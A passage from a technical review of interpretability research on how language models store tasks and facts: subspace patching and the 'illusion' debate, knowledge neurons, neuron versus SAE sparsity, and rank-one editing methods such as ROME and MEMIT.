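The rest of the activation can also be useful. In another experiment, Tang and colleagues measured how adding examples to a prompt changes the activation, then added only part of that change to the activation for the prompt without examples. Adding the part outside the subspace gave 39% accuracy with one example and 58% with twelve. Adding the part inside gave 51% and about 66%, and the full model scored 55% and 75%. The subspace carries more of the recoverable signal, but the 0% in the main experiment depends on that experiment's setup.

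The random control is also weak. On average, 73 random directions out of 4,096 contain only 1.8% of the squared length of any change, so patching them was bound to have little effect. The subspace from an unrelated task is a fairer comparison, and the top 73 principal components of ordinary activations would be fairer still because they would allow a much larger change.

Tang and colleagues limit their conclusion to structured families of tasks. They do not claim that the whole computation is low-dimensional or that one subspace explains all responses to prompts.

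### Task vectors and function vectors

Earlier work found that a single vector can be enough to make a model perform a task. *Understanding Task Vectors in In-Context Learning* (Dong, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) illustrates the *task vector* method, which dates from 2023, with the prompt "hot → cold, up → down, day → night, dark →". An experimenter saves the activation at the last arrow and inserts it at the arrow in a new prompt, "big →". The model can then give the opposite of "big" without any examples in the new prompt. Because the new prompt contains a different word, the vector must carry some information about the task, not only the answer to the first prompt.

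*Function vectors* are similar to task vectors, but come from selected attention heads. The experimenter uses patching to find heads that matter for in-context learning, sums their outputs at the last token, and adds the result to the residual stream of a prompt without examples. *Just-in-time and distributed task representations in language models* (2025) concludes that task vectors and function vectors extract similar information.

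The single vector for each task only has to select the task, so it doesn't show that the task is one-dimensional. The model must still use its weights to compute the answer, such as the opposite of "big". The activations involved in that computation may need many more dimensions, and they differ from one question to the next.

A single vector also can't specify every task. Dong and colleagues propose that an injected task vector works like a single example, formed as a weighted sum of the original ones. In a simplified transformer, they show why this matters. One layer of linear attention in effect multiplies a new input by a matrix that is proportional to

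y₁x₁ᵀ + y₂x₂ᵀ + … + yₙxₙᵀ

where xᵢ and yᵢ are the input and answer of example i. With one combined example, the sum has a single term and the matrix has rank one, so every output is a multiple of the same vector. Such a matrix cannot send x to y and also y to x when the two point in different directions. Dong and colleagues built one-to-one mappings that no rank-one predictor can solve, and task vectors failed on them in real language models as well. Injecting several vectors into prompts that already had examples improved results on a range of tasks.

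A function vector behaves like a sum of contributions from the examples in the prompt. In *How Few-Shot Examples Add Up*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) extracted a vector for each example by blocking attention to the others. In Gemma 2 2B, a weighted sum of these vectors closely matched the vector from the whole prompt, with an average cosine similarity of at least 0.925, and injecting the sum produced most of the same effect. The weights change with the context, so the vector for a task varies with the prompt. For example, when some examples fit more than one rule, attention heads attend more to the unambiguous ones.

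*Just-in-time and distributed task representations in language models* found that vectors that transfer a task effectively appear mainly at particular tokens, such as the colon before an answer. A subspace estimated at one token may therefore miss the same task at another. The paper also found that function vectors did not transfer tasks at all in Gemma 3 models.

### Linear maps from subjects to facts

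For facts, the main evidence comes from *linear relational embeddings*, which Hernandez, Wattenberg and colleagues (2023), in *Linearity of Relation Decoding in Transformer Language Models*, tested on 47 relations. The idea is that one linear map per relation can replace much of the model's computation. If s is the activation at the subject's last token (say, "Miles Davis") and o is the final-layer activation from which the model predicts the answer ("trumpet"), then

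o ≈ βWs + b

The matrix W contains the derivatives of o with respect to s, averaged over eight examples of the relation, and b is an average offset. W tends to underestimate the size of changes, and the factor β corrects for this.

Hernandez and colleagues counted how often the map gave the same first token as the full model, using only facts the model got right. In GPT-J, the two agreed for more than 60% of subjects in almost half the relations. Using the subject's initial vector in place of s worked much worse, so the early layers must first add the relevant information, as Geva and colleagues' account of recall suggests.

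The map also suggests how to change a fact. To make the model answer "guitar" for Miles Davis, one can take the final activation o′ from a guitarist such as Cat Stevens and shift the subject's activation by

Δs = W†(o′ − o)

Here W† is an approximate inverse of W. Inverting a matrix divides by its singular values, so a singular value of 0.01 would amplify noise a hundredfold. Hernandez and colleagues therefore inverted only the largest singular values, choosing the number separately for each relation. The shift then stays within a small subspace of the subject's activation space.

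Linear maps work poorly for some other relations. For company CEOs, no linear method matched the model on more than 6% of subjects, even though the comparison used only CEOs that the model knew. The model may store this information in a nonlinear form, or the information may not yet be in the subject's activation and later layers retrieve it. In both cases, a linear map from s will miss it.

Even where the maps work, they do not isolate individual relations. In *The Structure of Relation Decoding Linear Operators in Large Language Models*, Christ, Csiszárik and colleagues (2025) applied each relation's map to the subjects of every other relation. Some maps matched the answers for more than 70% of another relation's subjects. A map that finds the country of a capital city can also find the country of a dish, and the maps for the typical gender of an occupation and of a university degree are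 partly interchangeable. Some overlaps are unrelated to meaning. The map for a word's first letter also works for superlatives, probably because many superlatives start with the same token as the adjective.

Christ and colleagues also trained a compact model to generate all 47 matrices at once. It had under one million parameters, compared with 788 million for the original maps, and gave the correct answer more often. This comparison doesn't fairly measure how much structure the original maps share, because the compact model trained directly on the answers, while each original map used only eight examples. On new subjects from a larger set of 79 relations, such models averaged 42%, while always guessing the most common answer scored 30%. The maps are compressible, but some of their success comes from broad regularities, such as which answers are common.

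A subspace for "country of this city" may therefore be a subspace for countries in general, so editing it to change one relation could change others. A later section covers the separate question of how much the subspaces of different behaviours overlap.

### Can a patch work through an unused pathway?

Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023) objected in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* that patching a subspace can produce the expected answer through a pathway the model does not normally use.

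The paper's smallest example is a network that copies its input. An input x produces three hidden values, h = (x, 0, x), and the output is 2h₂ + h₃, which equals x. The third value carries the input to the output. The first also varies with the input but cannot affect the output, and the second could affect the output but is always zero.

Patching from an input of 5 into an input of 1 along v = (1, 1, 0)/√2, which leaves the third value unchanged, changes the hidden vector from (1, 0, 1) to (3, 2, 1). The output becomes 2·2 + 1 = 5, as if the patch had copied the input. The patch takes the difference of 4 in the first value and adds half of it to the second, which the output multiplies by two.

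In GPT-2 Small, the MLP down-projection maps 3,072 neurons to 768 dimensions, so at least 2,304 dimensions of the neuron activations, its *nullspace*, do not affect its output. Makelov and colleagues used prompts that introduce two people, such as Mary and John, and end just before naming the person John gives something to, so the next word should be "Mary". They trained DAS to find the direction that represents which name came first, then patched activations along it between prompts with the names in opposite orders. A successful patch makes the model choose "John". Their main score is the percentage reduction in the log-odds of the correct name over the wrong one. A score above 100% means the model prefers the wrong name on average.

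| What the patch replaces | Reduction in log-odds | Answers switched |
|---|---|---|
| All MLP neurons in layer 8 | −8% | 0.0% |
| One DAS direction in those neurons | 46.7% | 4.2% |
| The same direction without its nullspace part | 13.5% | 0.2% |
| The full residual stream after layer 8 | 123.6% | 54.8% |
| One DAS direction in the residual stream | 140.7% | 74.8% |

The MLP as a whole has little effect on this task, but one direction within it seems to matter. Most of that direction's effect depends on a component that cannot affect the output by itself. Subspaces of 100 dimensions had the same problem, and DAS found a direction with an even stronger effect after the MLP's weights were replaced with random matrices. In the residual stream, by contrast, removing the part of the direction that does not affect the relevant attention heads only lowered the score from 140.7% to 127.5%.

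Makelov and colleagues found the same pattern for facts in GPT-2 XL, where intervening along a DAS direction in the MLP neurons could change the model's answer for the Eiffel Tower's location from "Paris" to "Rome". They also showed that a rank-one edit such as ROME can work through an unused pathway, so a successful edit doesn't prove that the edited layer stored the fact.

Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), some of whom helped develop DAS, reject the word "illusion". In *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, they argue that activations naturally vary in the nullspace of later weights, so a faithful direction may also have a nullspace component. In the small network, even the direction of the third hidden value, (0, 0, 1), has one. Removing this component leaves (0, 0.4, 0.2), and patching with that vector gives 1.8 instead of 5. The direction that Makelov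 and colleagues consider correct would therefore fail the test.

This counterexample depends on scaling. The vector (0, 0.4, 0.2) is shorter than one, and Makelov and colleagues rescale such vectors to length one before patching. After rescaling, the output is 5 again. But the supposedly illusory direction v also gives 5 after the same treatment, because the network has only one output and both directions reduce to the same vector. The nullspace test therefore cannot distinguish the two directions in this network, and the example supports neither side.

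Wu and colleagues also object to the experiments. They regard switching only 4.2% of answers as a failure to find anything, regardless of the change in log-odds. If a patch lowers a probability from 0.505 to 0.5025, the log-odds fall by half but the answer stays the same. Makelov and colleagues had already argued that several components often contribute to the same task, so one that shifts the log-odds by half is important. In the experiment with facts, Wu and colleagues point out, each DAS direction was trained on a single pair of facts and so could have learned to produce one particular answer. They recommend training on many facts and testing on others. This criticism doesn't apply to the experiment with names, where Makelov and colleagues tested on new names and sentence templates.

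The two groups agree about where the information is. Wu and colleagues reproduced the main result, getting 70% accuracy with one direction in the residual stream and 4% with one in the MLP neurons. They concluded that the MLP carries hardly any information about name order, and found that no single attention head was enough to supply that information. A feature can therefore occupy one dimension of the residual stream even when many components contribute to it.

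### Which controls answer the objection?

Tanyel and Ayvaz propose comparing every subspace patch with a patch of the whole activation at the same place. If Δ is the difference between the source and base activations and w is the gradient of the output, patching along a unit direction d changes the output by approximately

(d·w)(d·Δ)

Over any full set of perpendicular directions, these effects add up to w·Δ, the effect of patching everything. Patching some of the directions can have a larger effect than patching all of them only if the remaining directions push the output back. In the small network, w = (0, 2, 1) and Δ = (4, 0, 4). The directions (1, 1, 0)/√2, (1, −1, 0)/√2 and (0, 0, 1) have effects of 4, −4 and 4, which sum to 4. The contributions of the first two directions cancel in every normal run, and patching only the first breaks that cancellation.

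DAS tends to find such directions if its training rewards a larger effect. Suppose Δ = (1, 0) and w = (1, 1). Patching everything and patching only along Δ each have an effect of 1, but patching along the direction halfway between Δ and w has an effect of 1.21. If w = (0, 1) instead, patching everything has no effect, but patching along the new halfway direction has an effect of 0.5.

Tanyel and Ayvaz tested this in fourteen models with up to 32 billion parameters. Just before the output, DAS with the usual cross-entropy objective had a larger effect than patching the whole activation on almost all tasks, and three times the effect on a sentiment task in Qwen2.5-0.5B. Training DAS to match the whole-activation effect, rather than to maximise the probability of an answer, removed most of the excess. Even the residual-stream direction that Makelov and colleagues consider faithful has a larger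 effect than its whole-activation patch (140.7% against 123.6%), so some of its effect may come from the training objective.

This comparison can reveal a suspicious result, but passing it doesn't show that a result is sound. In the small network, patching along v has exactly the same effect as patching everything. Researchers therefore also need to test on new examples and check whether the effect remains after removing the nullspace component. Patching the residual stream instead of the MLP neurons also helps, because everything the model computes at a token passes through it.

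The concept-subspace experiment does well by these standards. Tang and colleagues patched the residual stream, chose their directions without training on patched outputs, and tested on held-out questions. Patching the subspace also restored less than patching the full activation, so an unused pathway probably doesn't explain their result. But these controls don't show whether the subspace carries the task or just the answer.

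### Features that need more than one direction

Some features, such as the rings of months and weekdays mentioned earlier, take up a small subspace rather than a single direction. Karkada, Korchinski and colleagues (2026), in *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations*, trace these shapes to the training text. How often two months occur together depends only on the number of months between them. A co-occurrence table with this symmetry has sine and cosine waves as its eigenvectors, and the slowest pair of waves places the twelve months evenly around a circle. Faster waves can add further dimensions. Karkada and colleagues derived this geometry for word embeddings and found that it matches the geometry in large language models. In their analysis, the geometry can persist even if no sentence in the text mentions two months together.

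A model's representation of a quantity can form a curve. For example, a model must track how many characters it has written to break lines at a fixed width. According to *When Models Manipulate Manifolds* (2026), this count follows a curve through a subspace with more than one dimension but far fewer dimensions than possible counts. Representations can also form surfaces. *Sky sphere representation in language models* (2026) studied seven open-weight models with 32 to 235 billion parameters, using prompts about which objects are close together in the sky. In six of them, a linear function of the top principal components recovered an object's position on the celestial sphere, with typical errors as low as 12 to 21 degrees. The relevant directions were among roughly the top eight components.

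Some points on a smooth shape may not represent anything. Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim (2026), in *Spokes, not a Ring*, moved activations gradually around the weekday circle and found that the model's behaviour changed in steps, with seven stable regions. They looked in the gaps for times of day, uncertainty between days and ordinary text, and found none there. An edit that moves an activation partway from Monday to Tuesday may therefore have no effect until it crosses a boundary. The average of all seven days falls at the centre of the circle, far from any of them. Deleting only one of the plane's two directions would leave much of the information about weekdays in the other.

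## Do a few neurons or features carry a task or fact?

A small subspace can involve every neuron in a layer, because each of its directions can combine all of them. A stronger claim is that a task or fact depends on a few individual units, either MLP neurons or SAE features. This could mean that only a few units fire, that a few are sufficient to produce the answer, or that a particular few are necessary for it.

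Few neurons can fire on a prompt, and a few can be enough to produce the answer, without any particular neuron being necessary. Papers often treat these three properties as one. Suppose ten of a layer's thousand neurons fire on a prompt, each adds 0.5 to the score for "Paris", and the model answers "Paris" if the total is at least 1. Any two of the ten are enough to produce the answer, so no particular neuron is necessary, and removing the answer requires silencing nine.

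In Llama 3.1 8B, about 200 neurons are enough to choose between singular and plural verbs. Predicting each token of ordinary text takes a modest share of a model's neurons, but in a large model that can be hundreds of thousands. Changing a few neurons usually doesn't remove a fact.

### Key-value memories and knowledge neurons

The idea that neurons work like entries in a memory comes from Geva, Schuster and colleagues (2020), in *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Are Key-Value Memories*. They write the MLP as

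MLP(x) = f(xKᵀ)V

Neuron i fires when the input x resembles the i-th row of K, its key. It then adds its activation times the i-th row of V, its value, to the output. (In ROME, by contrast, the key is the whole vector of neuron activations.)

Geva and colleagues sampled 160 neurons from a 16-layer model trained on Wikipedia articles. For each neuron, a graduate student looked for patterns in the 25 pieces of text that activated it most. The students found at least one pattern for every neuron, and 3.6 on average. In the lower layers, the texts often ended in the same word, such as "substitutes". In the upper layers, they more often shared a topic, such as television shows. But 10 to 50% of a layer's 4,096 neurons fired on a typical input. In at least 68% of cases, the token that scored highest in the layer's output was not the top-scoring token of any single neuron, so predictions mostly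 came from combinations of neurons.

Dai, Dong and colleagues (2021), in *Knowledge Neurons in Pretrained Transformers*, made a bolder claim, that a handful of neurons express each fact. They studied BERT, an older model that fills in blanks, with prompts such as "The capital of Ireland is __". Each neuron received the score

Attr = w ∫₀¹ P′(αw) dα

where w is the neuron's normal activation, P is the probability of the correct answer as a function of that activation, and P′ is its derivative. The integral equals P(w) − P(0), so the score is the probability lost when this neuron alone goes to zero. Dai and colleagues kept the neurons that scored at least 20% of the maximum on most of the different wordings of a fact.

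This left 4.13 neurons per fact on average. Setting them to zero lowered the probability of the correct answer by 29%, and doubling their activations raised it by 31%. Two facts with the same relation shared 1.23 of these neurons on average, and two facts with different relations shared 0.09.

The figure of about four neurons is weak evidence about BERT, because the procedure adjusted its cut-off until the average for each relation was between two and five. The effect is also modest, since a 29% fall would take a probability of 0.80 to 0.57 and the model would still give the same answer. Scoring one neuron at a time misses backups. If either of two neurons can supply the answer alone, removing one changes nothing, so both score zero.

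Niu, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *What does the Knowledge Neuron Thesis Have to do with Knowledge?*, ran the same search on grammar and found equally small sets of neurons. In BERT, the same neuron turned up for every noun they paired with "these" or "those". Silencing it made plural words such as "several" and "both" less likely, along with "scattered", which isn't grammatically plural but often appears before plural nouns. Niu and colleagues concluded that such neurons store patterns of word use, which don't amount to knowledge.

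They also found that changing these neurons rarely changes the model's output. The changes overturned at most 5.2% of BERT's grammatical choices. For facts, they cite success rates between 1.66% and 47.86%, depending on the model and dataset. ROME produced the new answer on at least 96% of its own prompts but did much worse on synonyms and reversed statements. After an edit that made GPT-2 XL recommend a lawyer for a toothache, the model still recommended a dentist for "tooth pain".

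The grammar result shows that the search isn't specific to facts, but it doesn't show that facts are stored elsewhere. Failure on reversed statements is also weak evidence against the thesis, since a model may store "Ottawa is the capital of Canada" separately from "Canada's capital is Ottawa". The low success rates are a bigger problem, because they suggest that the model can usually produce an answer without the neurons that the search finds, even though those neurons contribute to it.

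Meanwhile, other researchers were giving up on neurons because many are *polysemantic*, meaning they respond to several apparently unrelated things. Anthropic (2023) argued that the neuron is not a natural unit for human understanding and turned to SAE features. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, an October 2026 essay that argues for returning to neurons, Cammarata recounts that the median neuron in a one-layer model scored 0 on Anthropic's 14-point interpretability scale.

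### About 200 neurons suffice for subject–verb agreement

Knowledge-neuron experiments silence the chosen neurons and leave the rest alone. Arora and colleagues also did the reverse: they kept a chosen set of units, or *circuit*, and replaced all the others with their average activations. Their prompts were sentence openings such as "The secretaries near the cars", which should continue with "have" and not "has". They measured the model's preference m, the score of the correct verb form minus the score of the wrong one, and defined

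faithfulness = (m(circuit only) − m(nothing)) / (m(full model) − m(nothing))

completeness = (m(all but the circuit) − m(nothing)) / (m(full model) − m(nothing))

where "nothing" means that every unit has its average value. Faithfulness tests whether the circuit suffices, and completeness tests whether the model needs it. A perfect circuit scores 1 on faithfulness and, despite the name, 0 on completeness.

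Suppose m is 4 in the full model, 0 with every unit averaged, 3.6 with only the circuit intact and 0.4 with only the circuit averaged. Faithfulness is then 0.9 and completeness is 0.1. If the units' effects are additive, the two scores sum to 1, so completeness adds no information. It becomes useful when some units can substitute for others. For example, if either of two neurons could produce the whole preference alone, a circuit containing just one of them would score 1 on both measures.

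Llama 3.1 8B has about 459,000 MLP neurons, far too many to test every set, so Arora and colleagues ranked them by estimated effect. The simplest estimate multiplies the change in a neuron's activation when the subject switches between singular and plural by the gradient of m with respect to that activation. Because the model is nonlinear, the gradient at one point can be misleading, so *integrated gradients* averages it over several points between the two activations. A newer method, *RelP*, keeps the nonlinear parts of the computation, such as the attention weights, fixed at their values for the current sentence. The remaining computation is linear, so one gradient calculation is enough. Arora and colleagues used this simplification only to rank neurons, then tested the resulting circuits in the original model.

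The neurons were ranked on 300 pairs of sentences for each of four sentence types, and the circuits were tested on 40 new pairs. With RelP, about 200 neurons (counting a neuron separately at each token) gave nearly perfect faithfulness and completeness. For this task, a small set of neurons is sufficient and, as a set, necessary.

The result depends on measuring neuron activations before the down-projection; circuits made of MLP outputs had to be about 100 times larger. Each neuron adds a multiple of one fixed vector to the output, and that vector usually has thousands of nonzero entries. In a layer with four outputs, a neuron that writes (0.5, −0.5, 0.5, 0.5) counts as one unit before the down-projection and four after it. An SAE trained on the outputs can recover the sparsity by learning that vector as a feature. Earlier circuit studies had compared SAE features with MLP outputs, which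 made neurons look much less sparse than they are. When Arora and colleagues used RelP and the activations before the down-projection, neuron circuits were about as small as SAE circuits and had no reconstruction error.

However, the task only requires the model to prefer one of two verb forms. Two hundred neurons are enough for that, but not for writing the sentence. The other neurons also still supply their average activations, which carry whatever the test sentences have in common.

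Arora and colleagues also traced a fact that takes two steps to recall. To name the capital of the state containing Dallas, a model has to get from Dallas to Texas and then to Austin. In the instruction-tuned Llama 3.1 8B, 257 neurons passed the attribution threshold for this question. The researchers picked 23 with meaningful descriptions and sorted them into six groups, such as "Texas" and "say a capital". Multiplying a group's activations by a factor between −4 and 4 changed the top answer for five of the six groups, and suppressing the "Texas" group made the model name the capitals of other states. Across 50 such questions, changing a single "say a capital" neuron could switch the top answer from the capital to the state in most cases.

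That neuron seems to serve the relation, not any single fact, so silencing it to remove the fact about one capital would damage facts about many others. The experiment also shows that these neurons can control the answer, but not that the 23 suffice, because multiplying an activation by −4 can have effects that never occur in normal use.

### How many neurons does ordinary text need?

*Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, November 2026), from the interpretability company Goodfire, reported that most neuron activations hardly matter on ordinary text. The paper studied Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model, in which a router sends each token to a few of many small MLPs, called experts. Silencing the weakest 92.2% of the neuron activations in the chosen experts raised the model's loss, its average prediction error, by only 2.9%.

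The claim is that the strongest 7.8% of activations for each token are nearly sufficient for the model's performance. These can be different neurons for every token, so the result doesn't identify a fixed set for any task. The 2.9% increase in loss is also not negligible. If the loss were 2, that increase would lower the typical probability of the correct next token by about 6%. An average over all text could also hide a much larger effect on a rare fact. *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability* (2026), a response to Goodfire's work, raises the related concern that the findings depend on which prompts the researchers test.

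Within two weeks of that response, the research group inneratom-ai repeated the measurement on 23 open models with 270 million to 35 billion parameters. inneratom-ai (2026), in *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, fixed the permitted rise in loss at 2.9% and measured how many neurons each model had to keep per token. As Gemma 3 models grow from 270 million to 27 billion parameters, the share falls from 37.9% to 21.5%. But the total number of neurons grows 36-fold, so the number the model needs rises from about 14,000 to about 286,000. The other families of ordinary (dense) models follow the same pattern:

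| Family | Model sizes | Neurons needed per token | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 | 270M to 27B | 14,000 to 286,000 | 20.5× |
| Qwen3 | 0.6B to 14B | 31,000 to 187,000 | 6.1× |
| OLMo | 1B to 7B | 45,000 to 105,000 | 2.3× |
| Granite | 2B to 8B | 121,000 to 170,000 | 1.4× |

The share for the largest Gemma 3 model is close to the 26% implied by the critical sparsity that Szatkowski and colleagues measured.

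Whether larger models count as sparser therefore depends on whether one reports the share or the number of neurons involved. The share is relevant to the cost of running the model. The number matters more for understanding or editing a computation by examining its neurons, and it grows with model size.

Goodfire's figure is also low partly because it excludes the neurons of Qwen3.6-35B-A3B's one shared expert, which processes every token and which Goodfire left intact. Counting the shared expert's neurons, inneratom-ai found that Goodfire's rule keeps about 18% of the active neurons. Ranking all active neurons together reduces the number needed to 12%, which is still low compared with the dense Gemma 3 models.

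These counts are hard to compare with the 200 neurons for verb agreement, because a circuit needs more neurons when it must preserve more of the model's behaviour. Low loss requires good probabilities for every possible next token, including its spelling, topic and style, while the agreement test involves only one pair of words.

Goodfire's larger claim is that neurons are understandable. Tigges and colleagues used AI agents to write short descriptions of neurons. Given a neuron's description, another model could tell passages that activate the neuron from random text with 95% accuracy. Random text is an easy comparison, since a description as vague as "sports" would often be enough. In preliminary work on Qwen3-32B, Cammarata estimates that about 90% of neuron poles have one main function, counting a neuron's positive and negative activations as separate poles. Cammarata acknowledges that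 the estimate depends on the threshold between weak and strong activations.

The neurons inside experts may also look more selective than they are, because they receive only the tokens that the router sends them. In two mixture-of-experts models, inneratom-ai replaced the router's sorting with a standard clustering algorithm, and the neurons looked almost as selective. This suggests that much of the selectivity comes from the sorting. The group has not yet run this check on Goodfire's model.

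Even if Cammarata's estimate is right, it doesn't show how many neurons a fact needs, because every neuron could have one job while each fact still depends on hundreds of them.

### Facts usually survive changes to a few neurons

Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, published by Anthropic, switched neurons off and examined both what makes each one fire and what it adds to the model's output. Making a model get a fact wrong usually required changing many neurons, but these neurons generally represented concepts related to that fact. The model also recalled facts through several paths, which fits Hochman and colleagues' finding that most facts have at least one backup set of layers.

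A neuron can look polysemantic when it fires on unrelated topics but has the same effect on the output. For example, one neuron in layer 28 of Llama 3.1 8B Instruct fires for prompts about the password-cracking tool John the Ripper and for prompts about the author of the fourth Gospel. In both cases it makes the word "John" more likely, but an automatically written description of when it fires doesn't mention John. In the cases that Shone and Dunlap sampled, a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once about 1% of the time or less.

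The "John" neuron has a clear function but is a poor target for editing. Silencing it would weaken both answers, but other paths may keep each answer correct. A neuron can be easy to interpret without being specific to a fact or necessary for it. Redundant paths are also a reason to distrust unlearning methods that block only some of them. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (2026), Shone and Dunlap report that most of the unlearning methods they tested appear to hide hazardous knowledge instead of removing it.

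### Are SAE features more specific to facts?

If neurons serve many facts at once, SAE features might separate those facts better. Chen, Cao and colleagues (2025) tested this in *The Knowledge Microscope*, using Gemma 2 models with 2 and 9 billion parameters. They deleted the features or neurons selected for each fact and measured the percentage drop in the probability of the correct answer. Deleting features of the residual stream after the MLP lowered that probability by about 85%, roughly 1.9 times the effect of deleting neurons. Deleting only the most active feature lowered it by about 60%, three times as much as deleting a single neuron.

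They also tested selectivity by choosing features and neurons associated with five relations, then feeding the model sets of 2,591 facts and raising the share from those relations from 0 to 100% across sets. The features' average activation rose steadily with the share. The neurons were active even when none of the facts came from those relations, and their average activation changed little.

Some of this advantage may come from comparing residual-stream features with MLP neurons. The features can draw on everything that earlier layers have computed at that token, while a neuron belongs to a single MLP. Features taken from the MLP had a somewhat smaller effect than residual-stream features, but still a larger one than neurons. Chen and colleagues deleted a feature by replacing the activation with the SAE's reconstruction minus that feature, so reconstruction error may account for part of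 the fall. The selectivity test also pools all the facts from five relations, so it shows that features can distinguish these relations from others, but not that they can distinguish France's capital from Italy's. A neuron that adds the same word in several contexts, as the "John" neuron does, will be classed as unselective on this test.

On more general tests, neurons do better. Ye, Suzuki and colleagues (2025), in *Transformer Key-Value Memories Are Nearly as Interpretable as Sparse Autoencoders*, ran both kinds of unit through SAEBench, a set of tests designed for SAEs. They also tried keeping only the ten strongest neurons for each token, and included a randomly initialised model as a baseline. The results for a middle layer of Gemma 2 2B were:

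| Test | SAE features | All neurons | Ten strongest neurons | Random model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Predicting when a unit fires from its description | 0.78 | 0.71 | 0.77 | 0.68 |
| Classifying text from a few units | 0.85 | 0.83 | 0.77 | 0.80 |
| Separating correlated concepts | 0.170 | 0.041 | 0.045 | 0.004 |
| Variance of the MLP output retained | 70% | 100% | 16% | 100% |

Ye and colleagues conclude that SAEs have at most a small advantage. The first two tests can't show much of a difference, because even a random model scores nearly as well as a trained one. SAE features scored about four times better at separating correlated concepts, but the researchers call that score highly unstable.

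Dropping weak activations closes most of the gap on the description test, consistent with Goodfire's finding that strong activations are the easiest to describe. But the ten strongest neurons retain only 16% of the variance of the MLP's output, so describing only those neurons leaves out most of what the layer computes.

SAEBench also includes a test similar to knowledge editing, which tries to change one attribute of an entity, such as Japan's continent, without changing others, such as its capital. In Gemma 2 2B, the change succeeded about 0.2% of the time with SAE features and 1.2% with neurons. Both methods left the other attributes alone in at least 95% of cases, but that means little when the target attribute rarely changed either. Chen and colleagues' large effects are consistent with this result, because their experiment only had to make the correct answer less likely. Replacing an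 answer is harder, since one particular alternative has to become more likely than every other output.

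## How do editing methods protect other knowledge in the same layer?

Changing a few neurons or SAE features rarely replaces one answer with another. The most common editing methods change a whole weight matrix, which the model also uses to recall many other facts. To protect those facts, they make the change along directions that other keys rarely use. ROME and its successor MEMIT do this with a penalty, while the newer AlphaEdit and GEDIT also exclude some directions completely. None of these methods protects other knowledge perfectly, and after thousands of successive updates the accumulated damage can make a model unusable.

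### From a fact to a weight change

These methods are called *locate-then-edit*. To make a model say that Apple developed Chrome, ROME takes four steps:

1. **Choose a layer and a token.** The token is the last one of the subject, "Chrome". Meng and colleagues chose the layer by adding noise to the subject's vectors and finding which activations brought the answer back when restored. (Whether the choice of layer matters is a question for a later section.)
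2. **Read the key k.** The neuron activations that form the key depend on the preceding text, so ROME averages them over about 50 short random prefixes.
3. **Find a target value v\*.** Gradient descent searches for an MLP output that makes the model predict "Apple" when it replaces the real one. A second term keeps the predictions after "Chrome is a" close to the original ones. No weights change yet.
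4. **Solve for a weight change Δ** such that (W + Δ)k = v\*.

Some newer methods constrain the third step, which the next section covers. In *Capacity Allocation at the Source*, Chen, Deng and colleagues (2026) favour target changes with few large entries. Park and colleagues allow only two directions.

Let r = v\* − Wk be the required change in the value. The fourth step then requires Δk = r, which many choices of Δ satisfy. In Llama 3 8B, for example, each row of Δ has 14,336 entries and has to satisfy only one equation. ROME chooses the Δ that changes the values for other keys as little as possible.

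If the other keys are k₁, k₂, … , their *second-moment matrix* is C = k₁k₁ᵀ + k₂k₂ᵀ + … . A row d of Δ changes one entry of every value, and its squared changes over all the keys add up to dᵀCd. ROME minimises this sum subject to dᵀk = rᵢ, the required change in that entry. At the minimum, Cd is a multiple of k, so d is a multiple of C⁻¹k, and the constraint fixes the multiple. Stacking the rows gives the rank-one update introduced earlier, with Λ written out in full:

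Δ = r(C⁻¹k)ᵀ / (kᵀC⁻¹k)

Meng and colleagues don't have the keys from training, so they estimate C from Wikipedia text. The estimate only needs to be correct up to a constant factor, because multiplying C by a constant leaves Δ unchanged.

### An example with two neurons

Suppose a layer has two neurons and stores 100 keys equal to (1, 0) and one equal to (0, 1). Then C is diagonal with entries 100 and 1. The edit's key is k = (1, 1), so C⁻¹k = (0.01, 1) and kᵀC⁻¹k = 1.01. The table compares ROME's update with one that ignores C and one that forbids any change along the first direction.

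| Update | Δ | Change for (1, 0) | Change for (0, 1) | Total squared change over 101 keys |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ignore C | r(0.5, 0.5) | 0.5 r | 0.5 r | 25.25 ‖r‖² |
| Weight by C (ROME) | r(0.01, 0.99) | 0.01 r | 0.99 r | 0.99 ‖r‖² |
| Protect the first direction outright | r(0, 1) | 0 | r | 1.00 ‖r‖² |

All three updates make the edit succeed exactly. Weighting by C disturbs the common key about 50 times less, but disturbs the rare key more. Fully protecting the common key removes its remaining disturbance of 0.01 r, but makes the total disturbance slightly larger.

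The difference grows when the edit's key lies mostly along the protected direction. For k = (1, 0.1), ROME's update is r(0.5, 5), with a total squared change of 50 ‖r‖². Outright protection has to make the whole change through the small second entry, so its update is r(0, 10) and its total is 100 ‖r‖², slightly more than the 98 ‖r‖² from ignoring C. For k = (1, 0), outright protection makes the edit impossible.

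### MEMIT: many facts in one update

ROME stores one fact at a time. Meng, Sen Sharma and colleagues (2022), in *Mass-Editing Memory in a Transformer*, introduced MEMIT, which stores thousands at once. Let the columns of K₁ be the keys of the edits, the columns of R the required changes, and the columns of K₀ the other keys. Demanding ΔK₁ = R exactly would probably cause conflicts or severe damage, according to *On the Geometric Bottlenecks of Cross-Lingual Knowledge Editing* (2026). MEMIT therefore minimises

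‖ΔK₁ − R‖² + ‖ΔK₀‖²

Setting the derivative to zero gives Δ(K₁K₁ᵀ + K₀K₀ᵀ) = RK₁ᵀ. With C₀ = K₀K₀ᵀ, the solution is

Δ = RK₁ᵀ(C₀ + K₁K₁ᵀ)⁻¹

In practice, C₀ is the average of kkᵀ over sampled text, multiplied by a constant λ of about 15,000 that sets how strongly to protect old knowledge. *A Unified Framework for Model Editing* (2024) describes ROME and MEMIT as two versions of one objective, with the new fact as a strict constraint in ROME and as a squared error in MEMIT. MEMIT can therefore make less than the required change. In the two-neuron example, with C₀ = C, it makes half of the required change, and the disturbance of (1, 0) falls to 0.005 r.

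MEMIT also spreads the change over several layers, such as layers 3 to 8 in GPT-J. It computes the target at the last of these layers and then edits them in order. It edits the first layer to close a sixth of the gap to the target, the next to close a fifth of what remains, and so on.

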